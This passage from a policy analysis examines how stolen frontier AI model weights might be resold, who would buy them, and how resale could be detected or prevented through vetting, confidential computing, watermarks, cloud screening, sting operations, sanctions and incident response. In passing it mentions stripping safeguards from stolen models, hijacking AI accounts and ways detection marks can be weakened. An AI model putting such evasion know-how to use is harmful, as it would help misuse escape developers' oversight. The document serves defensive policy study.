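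How soon this happened would depend on the first buyer. In the model, neither buyer minds if others have the information too, but Ali and colleagues acknowledge that real buyers may lose out when others have it, which can deter them from reselling. A spy agency that bought stolen weights for hacking would not want its rivals to have them too, or the developer to learn of the leak. A broker such as Operation Zero, by contrast, makes its money by reselling.

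### What buyers could get instead

Open-weight models are the most obvious substitute for stolen weights. Buyers can download one without trusting a criminal or revealing their interest to anyone, and its safeguards are as easy to remove as a stolen model's. If free models keep catching up as quickly as GLM-5.3 did with Mythos Preview, a buyer of stolen weights would be paying for a lead of about five months.

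The cost of training a comparable model from scratch also falls. Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of language ability halves about every 8.4 months, with a range of 5.3 to 13 months. After two years, it would take about a seventh as much computation, though the range allows for anything from a quarter to less than a twentieth. Even at the slowest rate, stolen weights would lose value, though more slowly for buyers with few chips and no researchers.

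Buyers who want today's best model can often rent access through someone else's account. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) describes "LLMjacking", in which criminals hijack a company's account with an AI provider and leave the company to pay the bill. Google's investigators saw fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in one day, and found that some groups specialised in breaking in while others resold the access. *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that average underground prices for stolen AI accounts more than doubled during the year.

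Those rising prices show that criminals will pay for strong models, which is good news for anyone hoping to sell weights. But they also show that stolen weights would compete with an existing market in hijacked access, where customers need no servers and the victim pays for the chips. With hijacked access, however, the developer's safeguards usually still apply, and the account may stop working at any time.

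A company can distil its own model from a rival's answers. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accuse six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of taking billions of tokens from American models this way. The agencies think the Chinese government probably knew about it, and they say distillation greatly shortened the companies' development times. They also describe "transfer stations", resellers that hide where a request comes from and get around the developers' bans on certain countries.

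Some details in the advisory look careless. It lists GPT-5 among the models it says DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out. The general accusation does not depend on that date. According to Mitchell, Google has separately reported regular campaigns against its own models, some with more than 100 million prompts.

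If the agencies are right, Chinese companies were getting much of what they wanted without stealing any weights, which gives a state less reason to steal them. But distillation can copy only what a model shows in its answers. If a developer's classifiers block questions about dangerous viruses, the copying company gets few answers on that subject to train on. The agencies also advise developers to subtly alter the answers they give suspected copiers, which would make the copies worse.

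Ordinary users of AI therefore have little reason to buy stolen weights. Demand would come mainly from people who want help that hosted models refuse to give and that open-weight models are not yet good enough to give. The number of these buyers and the amount they would pay vary by type of buyer.

### States as buyers

The nearest equivalent to Khan's customers would be a state that lacks the hackers to steal weights from a frontier developer but has chips, engineers and several million dollars to spend. It could test a sample properly and run many copies of the model at once. It would also value privacy, because a spy agency that used an American company's service would reveal its targets to that company.

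A state offered stolen weights could instead openly ask the state that stole them for help, or adapt a free model for most purposes. Buying them illicitly might also anger both the thief state and the developer's government. A state would be most interested in a model with an unusually large advantage in something like hacking or weapons research, where a few months' lead could matter.

A state would probably be the custodian's best first customer, because it could pay for exclusivity and would have reasons to honour it. But the purchase would create a second group of custodians who could also sell the weights. If each state had 200 people with access, and each person had a 0.1% chance of selling in a given year, the yearly risk of a further sale would rise from 18% to about 33%.

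### Criminals as buyers

Criminals have shown that they want powerful models and will steal weakly protected ones. According to Mitchell, attackers took a healthcare organisation's proprietary AI model and drug research, then demanded a ransom for not publishing them. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026) lists unfinished model weights belonging to a few customers among the data that intruders accessed at the AI company Fireworks in October 2026. Neither case is known to involve a frontier model.

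In the healthcare case, the thieves tried to sell the model back to its owner. This makes economic sense because an owner knows what the file is worth without seeing a sample. Their choice suggests that criminals do not yet see an easy market for weights, although a specialised medical model may simply interest fewer buyers than a general one.

Most fraudsters do not need a frontier model, and a hijacked account is cheaper than two servers to run stolen weights on. A gang that breaks into companies might pay more for a model that never refuses and gives the developer no record of its use. It would want a clear advantage over free models and would probably wait for the price to fall, which could happen after a few resales.

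A gang could also buy the weights, remove the safeguards and charge others to use the model. Criminals already run a similar trade with stolen accounts. A gang with enough chips could serve thousands of people who could never have bought or run the model themselves, and it would have little control over what they did with it.

### Would-be mass killers as buyers

People who want to kill as many others as possible are a much smaller group, and most would make poor customers. They may have little money and no contacts among government engineers. A custodian willing to sell to a broker might refuse to deal with them, out of conscience and fear of the consequences. None of the confirmed buyers from Khan's network was a terrorist group.

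Such people do try to use AI. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists biological misuse, along with fraud and hacking, among seven kinds of harm the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. A buyer would still need a laboratory and practical skill to make a weapon, but the developer could not notice or stop attempts to misuse a stolen copy.

Weights lose their commercial value quickly, but this offers less protection against biological attacks, because a model that can help with one can still do so after its price has fallen. Someone planning an attack might get the model through an unrestricted criminal service, or for free after a leak, without ever meeting the custodian who first sold it.

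If open-weight models match the stolen model within months, the theft would only make the danger arrive sooner. Stolen weights would add the most danger if developers of open models managed to leave the relevant knowledge out of training, while closed models still contained it, behind safeguards on their developers' servers.

### When resale is likely

A sale looks unlikely if the state that stole the weights keeps them secret and uses them in one place. If each of 30 custodians has the same assumed 0.1% chance of selling per year, the chance that at least one sells within five months is about 1%. A seller would risk prison or death for a file that is hard to prove genuine, may bring in only one large payment, and will soon compete with a free download. Most buyers could also get what they need from an open-weight model or a hijacked account. The absence of any known sale fits this view,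 but it is weak evidence because no theft of a frontier model has come to light either.

A sale becomes more likely if the state that stole the weights wants its whole economy to benefit. It might give them to several companies and agencies, so that 1,000 people have access, and steal each new model as the old one ages. If each person still has a 0.1% chance of selling each year, the chance of at least one sale within three years is about 95%. The cases of Williams and the database insiders suggest that some people in such a large group would be tempted, and brokers have already shown that they will buy before they have a customer.

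Demand would be strongest if closed models moved well ahead of open ones and developers got better at stopping account theft and distillation. A stolen copy would then be more valuable, and the price might be high enough to outweigh a seller's fear of punishment. The state's attitude could matter just as much. A government that relied on one powerful director to exploit the model, and asked him as few questions as Pakistan asked Khan, could face a serious risk of resale even if very few people held the weights.

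## How onward sale of weights could be detected or prevented

Khan's network left evidence at almost every stage of a sale because it sold physical equipment. A custodian who sells stolen model weights needs only a copy of the file and a buyer, so investigators would have few of the kinds of clues that exposed Khan. They would rely much more on evidence from people, payments and the buyer's use of the model.

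### What gave Khan away

Khan was also surprisingly open about his business. The Arms Control Association describes brochures for centrifuge equipment his laboratory handed out at arms fairs, and a 1999 advertisement in which the Pakistani government listed gas centrifuges for sale. American intelligence knew of at least 13 trips he made to North Korea. The table compares what outsiders could see of the network with what they could see of a sale of weights.

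| Where to look | Khan's network | A sale of weights |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising | Brochures and technical papers | Perhaps an anonymous offer to a broker |
| Suppliers | Faxes and telexes about orders for parts | Nothing, unless the buyer needs AI chips |
| Workshops | Drawings, invoices and staff in several countries | Nothing |
| Shipping | Crates on the *BBC China* | An encrypted transfer or a pocket-sized drive |
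| Money | Bank records, which mainly helped prosecutors afterwards | A large payment, probably in cryptocurrency |
| Informers | The Tinners, among others | Colleagues, brokers or buyers who might talk |
| Inspection | Familiar machines and uranium dust in Iran | An ordinary server room that no inspector has a right to enter |
| A customer's confession | Libya's machines, drawings and list of suppliers | The seller's name, but no proof that the buyer deleted every copy |

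Payments could be a more useful clue than they were in Khan's case. Most cryptocurrencies record every payment on a public ledger, so investigators who identify a broker's account can trace the people it paid. They would need a suspect first, because a payment of a few million dollars does not stand out by itself.

A stolen model's answers could also provide evidence of a sale, a kind of clue with no equivalent in Khan's case. A gang that rents out the model has to let strangers use it, so investigators could pose as customers and compare its answers with those the developer's own copy gives to the same questions. Close agreement would suggest theft but wouldn't prove it, because a rival model trained on the original's answers would also resemble it. Investigators couldn't run this test if a spy agency kept the model to itself.

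### Which measures are ready

Most of the possible countermeasures are unfinished, and several exist only as recommendations.

| Measure | Exists now | Prototype or proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing the first theft | Protection that stops most criminals | Protection against a state's top-priority operations |
| Tying weights to approved machines | Chips that keep data encrypted in memory | A tamper-proof module for weights |
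| Marking copies | Research methods | Routine marking of every copy |
| Watching chips and cloud services | Export licences for some hardware and models | Screening for stolen weights |
| Informers and undercover buyers | Ordinary intelligence and police work | None needed |
| Criminal penalties | Hacking and trade-secret laws, sanctions on brokers | A specific offence of selling stolen weights |
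| Holding the thief state answerable | General rules of international law | Agreed penalties |
| Responding to a known theft | Voluntary partnerships with developers | A published plan |

### Preventing the first theft

Preventing the first theft of the weights is the only measure that works against every later sale, and it doesn't require cooperation from the state trying to steal them. The security ratings that Faisal reports suggest that the leading American developers cannot yet prevent such a theft.

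Gekker and colleagues estimate that reaching the top security level will take five years or more. They recommend that, in the meantime, governments help AI companies vet staff with access to weights, as they do for defence contractors. Investigators would look at debts, foreign contacts and travel, and repeat the checks when someone's access changes. Ordinary commercial checks cover little beyond criminal records and past jobs. An American court has already convicted one insider, a former Google engineer, of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets for China's benefit.

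Three of the paper's contributors work for Irregular, which sells security assessments to AI companies and could profit from some of the recommendations. They disclose this, and RAND had independent reviewers check for bias. FDO's careless checks on Khan are reason enough to vet staff, even without the paper. But vetting covers only the developer's own staff, not the custodians in a state that has stolen the weights.

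People disagree about who should pay for and run this protection. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, argue that the protection is a national security responsibility and should not be a private business decision. The Cipher Brief's opinion piece *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* recommends a lead federal agency and classified briefings for developers. It warns that foreign hackers could know more about an unreleased model than American leaders do.

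Protection that eventually fails can still be useful. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites a July 2026 estimate by the UK AI Security Institute that the best open-weight models are four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking ability. A developer that held off thieves for six months would therefore remove much of the reason to buy the stolen model for hacking.

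### Weights that run only on approved machines

A developer can encrypt its weights and release the key only to approved machines, so that someone who copies only the encrypted file has nothing usable to sell. When a machine starts up, its chips send proof of what they are and which software they are running. If the proof is correct, the developer's system sends the key, and the machine decrypts the weights inside a protected area that even its administrators should not be able to read. This is called confidential computing, and some AI chips already support it.

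The protection ends as soon as anyone gets the decrypted weights, because an unencrypted copy runs on any suitable server. Researchers with physical access to chips have repeatedly broken into their protected areas, and a state that had stolen a machine would have plenty of time to try the same.

The experts in Gekker and colleagues' paper included a "tamper-proof secure weight module" among their top ten priorities. This specialised hardware would hold the weights and resist extraction. If it worked, a state would have to steal the whole device, and could then use the model but not copy it. A custodian in that state could therefore sell the model only once, just as Khan could sell each surplus centrifuge only once.

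Some designs protect only part of a model and scramble the rest, because the protected area is small or slow. *MirageNet* (2026), which presents a research prototype for models that run on customers' own devices, reports that scrambled weights can look different from the ordinary ones around them, making them easier for an attacker to find and restore. Even if a design hides every weight, whoever has the device can still query the model and train a replica on its outputs.

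A state that stole the weights could use the same technology to guard against its own staff. It could re-encrypt the file and release the key only to a few machines, so that hundreds of people could use the model but very few could copy it. This may be the most useful way hardware protection could limit resale, but the developer cannot make the state do it.

### Marks that identify a leaked copy

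A developer can make a different pattern of tiny changes to the weights in each copy without noticeably affecting how the model works. If a copy leaks, the developer can use the pattern to identify which one it was. Ten marks, each with two possible values, can distinguish 2¹⁰ = 1,024 copies. Even if the developer spread each mark over ten million parameters to make it harder to remove, all ten would occupy only 100 million, or 0.01% of a model with a trillion parameters.

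Someone who trains the model further or stores its numbers less precisely may make the marks harder to read. Someone with two differently marked copies can also compare them to find where the marks differ. Developers can recognise their own model without a mark by comparing the leaked file with the original, but they can use the mark to identify which copy was stolen, and so perhaps which data centre or employee to investigate.

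The developer's mark in a stolen copy of the weights would not identify who resold it. Every copy made in the state that stole it would carry the same mark, whether the seller was an engineer, a general or a contractor. Only that state could mark each custodian's copy separately. If two states had stolen the same copy, the developer could not even tell which state the seller came from.

### Watching chips and cloud services

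A buyer of stolen weights needs chips to run them, so companies that sell or rent chips could screen their customers. But a small buyer needs only one or two servers. Suppose, using invented figures, that 50,000 cloud customers rent that much and five of them are running stolen weights. Screening that caught four of the five and wrongly flagged 1% of the others would produce about 500 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real. Screening looks more practical for customers who want a thousand chips or more, because there are far fewer of them.

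A cloud company could also check whether files on its servers match a known stolen model, but only if it can read them. Confidential computing, which protects a developer's weights from thieves, prevents the company from reading those files and so can hide a buyer's stolen copy.

Export controls on the model itself restrict lawful users, but someone selling a stolen copy would not apply for a licence. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) describes a directive of 12 June 2026 that required a licence before Anthropic could give any foreigner access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it immediately suspended both models for all its customers.

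### Informers and undercover buyers

Human sources would matter more than they did against Khan, because a sale of weights would leave few other visible signs. An agency could pose as a broker for stolen weights, much as the CIA's front companies posed as sellers of nuclear parts. A custodian who approached the agency would have to offer a sample, and the developer could quickly tell whether the sample was genuine.

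Police could also pose as sellers to make buyers more suspicious. If a gang would pay $10 million for a genuine model but thinks only one offer in ten is real, it should pay at most $1 million before testing the file. Fake offers cost almost nothing to make. They would work best against criminals, since a state has better ways to check what it is buying.

Undercover buying has dangers. A large enough offer might tempt a custodian who would otherwise not have sold, and the custodian would still have a copy after the deal. The agency would know the seller's identity but could not arrest them without the thief state's help. If the agency asked for that help, someone might warn the seller, as someone apparently warned Khan before the ISI searched his aircraft in 2000.

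### Criminal penalties

American law already covers much of this conduct, since it punishes both stealing trade secrets and knowingly buying stolen ones. It applies to a foreigner's conduct abroad only if part of the offence took place in the United States. The original theft probably would have happened there, but prosecutors would have to connect it to a later deal between two foreigners in another country.

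President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 did not change this. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), requires prosecutors to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers, but it creates no offence of selling stolen weights.

A new offence would probably add little, because the main obstacle is catching the seller. Penalties are more likely to deter brokers and buyers, who may want to travel or use foreign banks. The United States has sanctioned Operation Zero, and governments could do the same to a broker dealing in weights.

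### Making the thief state answerable

If foreign courts cannot reach a custodian, other governments can pressure the state that employs the custodian. Under the UN International Law Commission's 2001 articles, a state is responsible for what its officials do in their official capacity, even if they disobey instructions. A custodian who copied a file at work and sold it privately would be a borderline case. For the state to be responsible, the act must also breach one of its international obligations. No treaty specifically forbids selling model weights, and Resolution 1540 covers only nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

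A political threat is more realistic. Governments could announce in advance that they will sanction a state if weights it stole reach criminals or terrorists. The Arms Control Association thought the lack of any agreed penalty was the most obvious gap in the rules against nuclear proliferation. Pakistan escaped serious punishment for Khan's sales, and a state that steals weights today could reasonably expect to escape it too.

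Gekker and colleagues want the United States to decide how it would respond to a theft of weights, with a detailed secret policy and a vaguer public warning. The policy should reserve some sanctions for a leak. If Washington imposed every available sanction for the theft, the thief state would face no further penalty if a copy leaked, and so would have less reason to guard the weights.

A resale would also be hard to prove. Gekker and colleagues write that the US government can usually work out who carried out a major cyberattack but finds it harder to prove this publicly. It did publicly accuse six Chinese companies of distillation, and Kelley (2026), in *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*, quotes the agencies calling the methods "aggressive, malicious, and targeted". But those companies had sent their questions to the developers' servers, which keep records.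 A resale between two people abroad would leave the developer no such record.

Diplomacy may also fail to prevent the original theft. In 2015 the United States and China agreed not to steal each other's commercial secrets by hacking. Lohn (2026), testifying to a US congressional commission on China, said he now heard less optimism that ideology would restrain China, which seems to treat hacking as one of many ways to acquire technology. However, a state that readily steals secrets may still guard its own carefully.

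A state that stole model weights would have selfish reasons to guard them from the first day. If they leaked, the state would lose its advantage over rivals, its theft would be revealed, and criminals might gain a tool to use against its own banks. Pakistan's centrifuges, by contrast, worked just as well after Libya had bought some, and Pakistan tightened its controls after Khan had embarrassed it.

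That reason weakens as the model ages. Once open-weight models match it in the areas the state cares about, the state may leave old copies on poorly guarded servers. Those copies could still help someone make a biological weapon.

Other governments could encourage a state that has stolen weights to guard them well. In 2007 the New York Times reported that the United States had secretly spent almost $100 million helping Pakistan guard its nuclear weapons. But similar help for a state that stole weights would look like a reward for stealing, and the state would have to admit the theft to accept it. A more modest step would be a confidential channel through which a government could report a leaked model without saying how it got the model. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) recommends international arrangements for communicating quickly about AI emergencies, which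 could include such a channel.

### Watching or acting

Because the CIA and MI6 waited so long to act, some shipments reached Libya, but governments later recovered most of the goods. A completed sale of weights might be impossible to reverse.

Suppose an agency learns that a custodian is looking for a buyer, and that the chance of a completed sale is 5% in any week. If the agency waits four weeks to learn more, the chance of a sale is:

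1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.19, or about 19%

If it waits 19 months, the length of time British intelligence knew about the Malaysian production before the seizure, the chance is almost 99%. The weekly chance of 5% is invented, but even at 1% a week the total would be more than half.

Before the first sale, an agency should usually act as soon as it can do so effectively. It might approach the custodian, expose the broker or tell the state that stole the weights, although any of these could reveal its source. The main reason to wait is a suspicion that several custodians have copies to sell, since stopping one might make the others more careful.

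Deciding whether to keep watching the seller or to act is harder after one sale. If the buyer is a spy agency that wants to keep the weights to itself, a few weeks of watching might reveal the seller and any other customers at little extra risk. If the buyer is a broker, each week of watching makes another sale more likely. Once someone posts the weights online, there is no reason to keep the leak secret, and a public warning would help potential victims prepare.

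### Responding to a known theft

Wasil and colleagues worked through a scenario in which an insider helps a foreign state steal the weights of a very powerful American model. They concluded that the US government would have few options after such a theft and should put most of its effort into prevention. They also recommended an emergency unit, a hotline staffed by people who could recognise an AI emergency, inspectors based inside AI companies, and regular drills.

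In early 2026 Gekker and colleagues found that the United States still had no clear commitment about how to respond to a theft. No office was responsible for extending existing deterrence policy to AI. Their experts ranked playbooks for responding to security incidents as the third most cost-effective improvement.

In *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump told security agencies to form partnerships with willing AI companies within 120 days. The agencies may share intelligence about threats, help vet staff and test the companies' defences. The memorandum defines "AI incident response" to cover data loss, but the term appears nowhere else in the public text. The definition may have been meant for a classified annex due within 90 days.

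Opinions differ on how much the federal response has achieved. The think tank IAPS welcomed Executive Order 14409 as a step towards institutions that can detect, respond to and recover from AI crises. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes the federal approach as still largely voluntary. Tucker (2026) reports in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that officials and companies were working on secret safety measures while lawmakers called the strategy "ad-hoc". Conner (2026) reports in *The Many Open Questions* that the administration had still not published its framework for frontier models in mid-October.

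Agencies may therefore have a plan that outsiders cannot see. For the plan to work well, agencies would have to share some of it, because software makers, cloud companies and hospitals would need to learn their roles before an emergency.

Wasil and colleagues are right that nobody could recover the file, but the developer could do more than they suggest, because it would still have an identical copy and could find out exactly what the stolen model can do. American analysts never had that advantage with Libya, whose progress they badly overestimated. The developer could run its copy without safeguards, see which software flaws the model finds most easily, and help the software's makers fix them before a buyer could use them. Executive Order 14409 directed the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse for finding and fixing such flaws. The clearinghouse has a wider purpose, but it could coordinate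 this work after a theft.

Biological risks would be harder to reduce this way, because people can't be protected as quickly as software can be patched. Governments could warn companies that make DNA to order and ask them to check customers more carefully. All of this depends on the developer knowing about the theft and reporting it quickly. A developer that finds only weak signs of a break-in has commercial reasons to keep investigating quietly, and a custodian could be selling the weights in the meantime.
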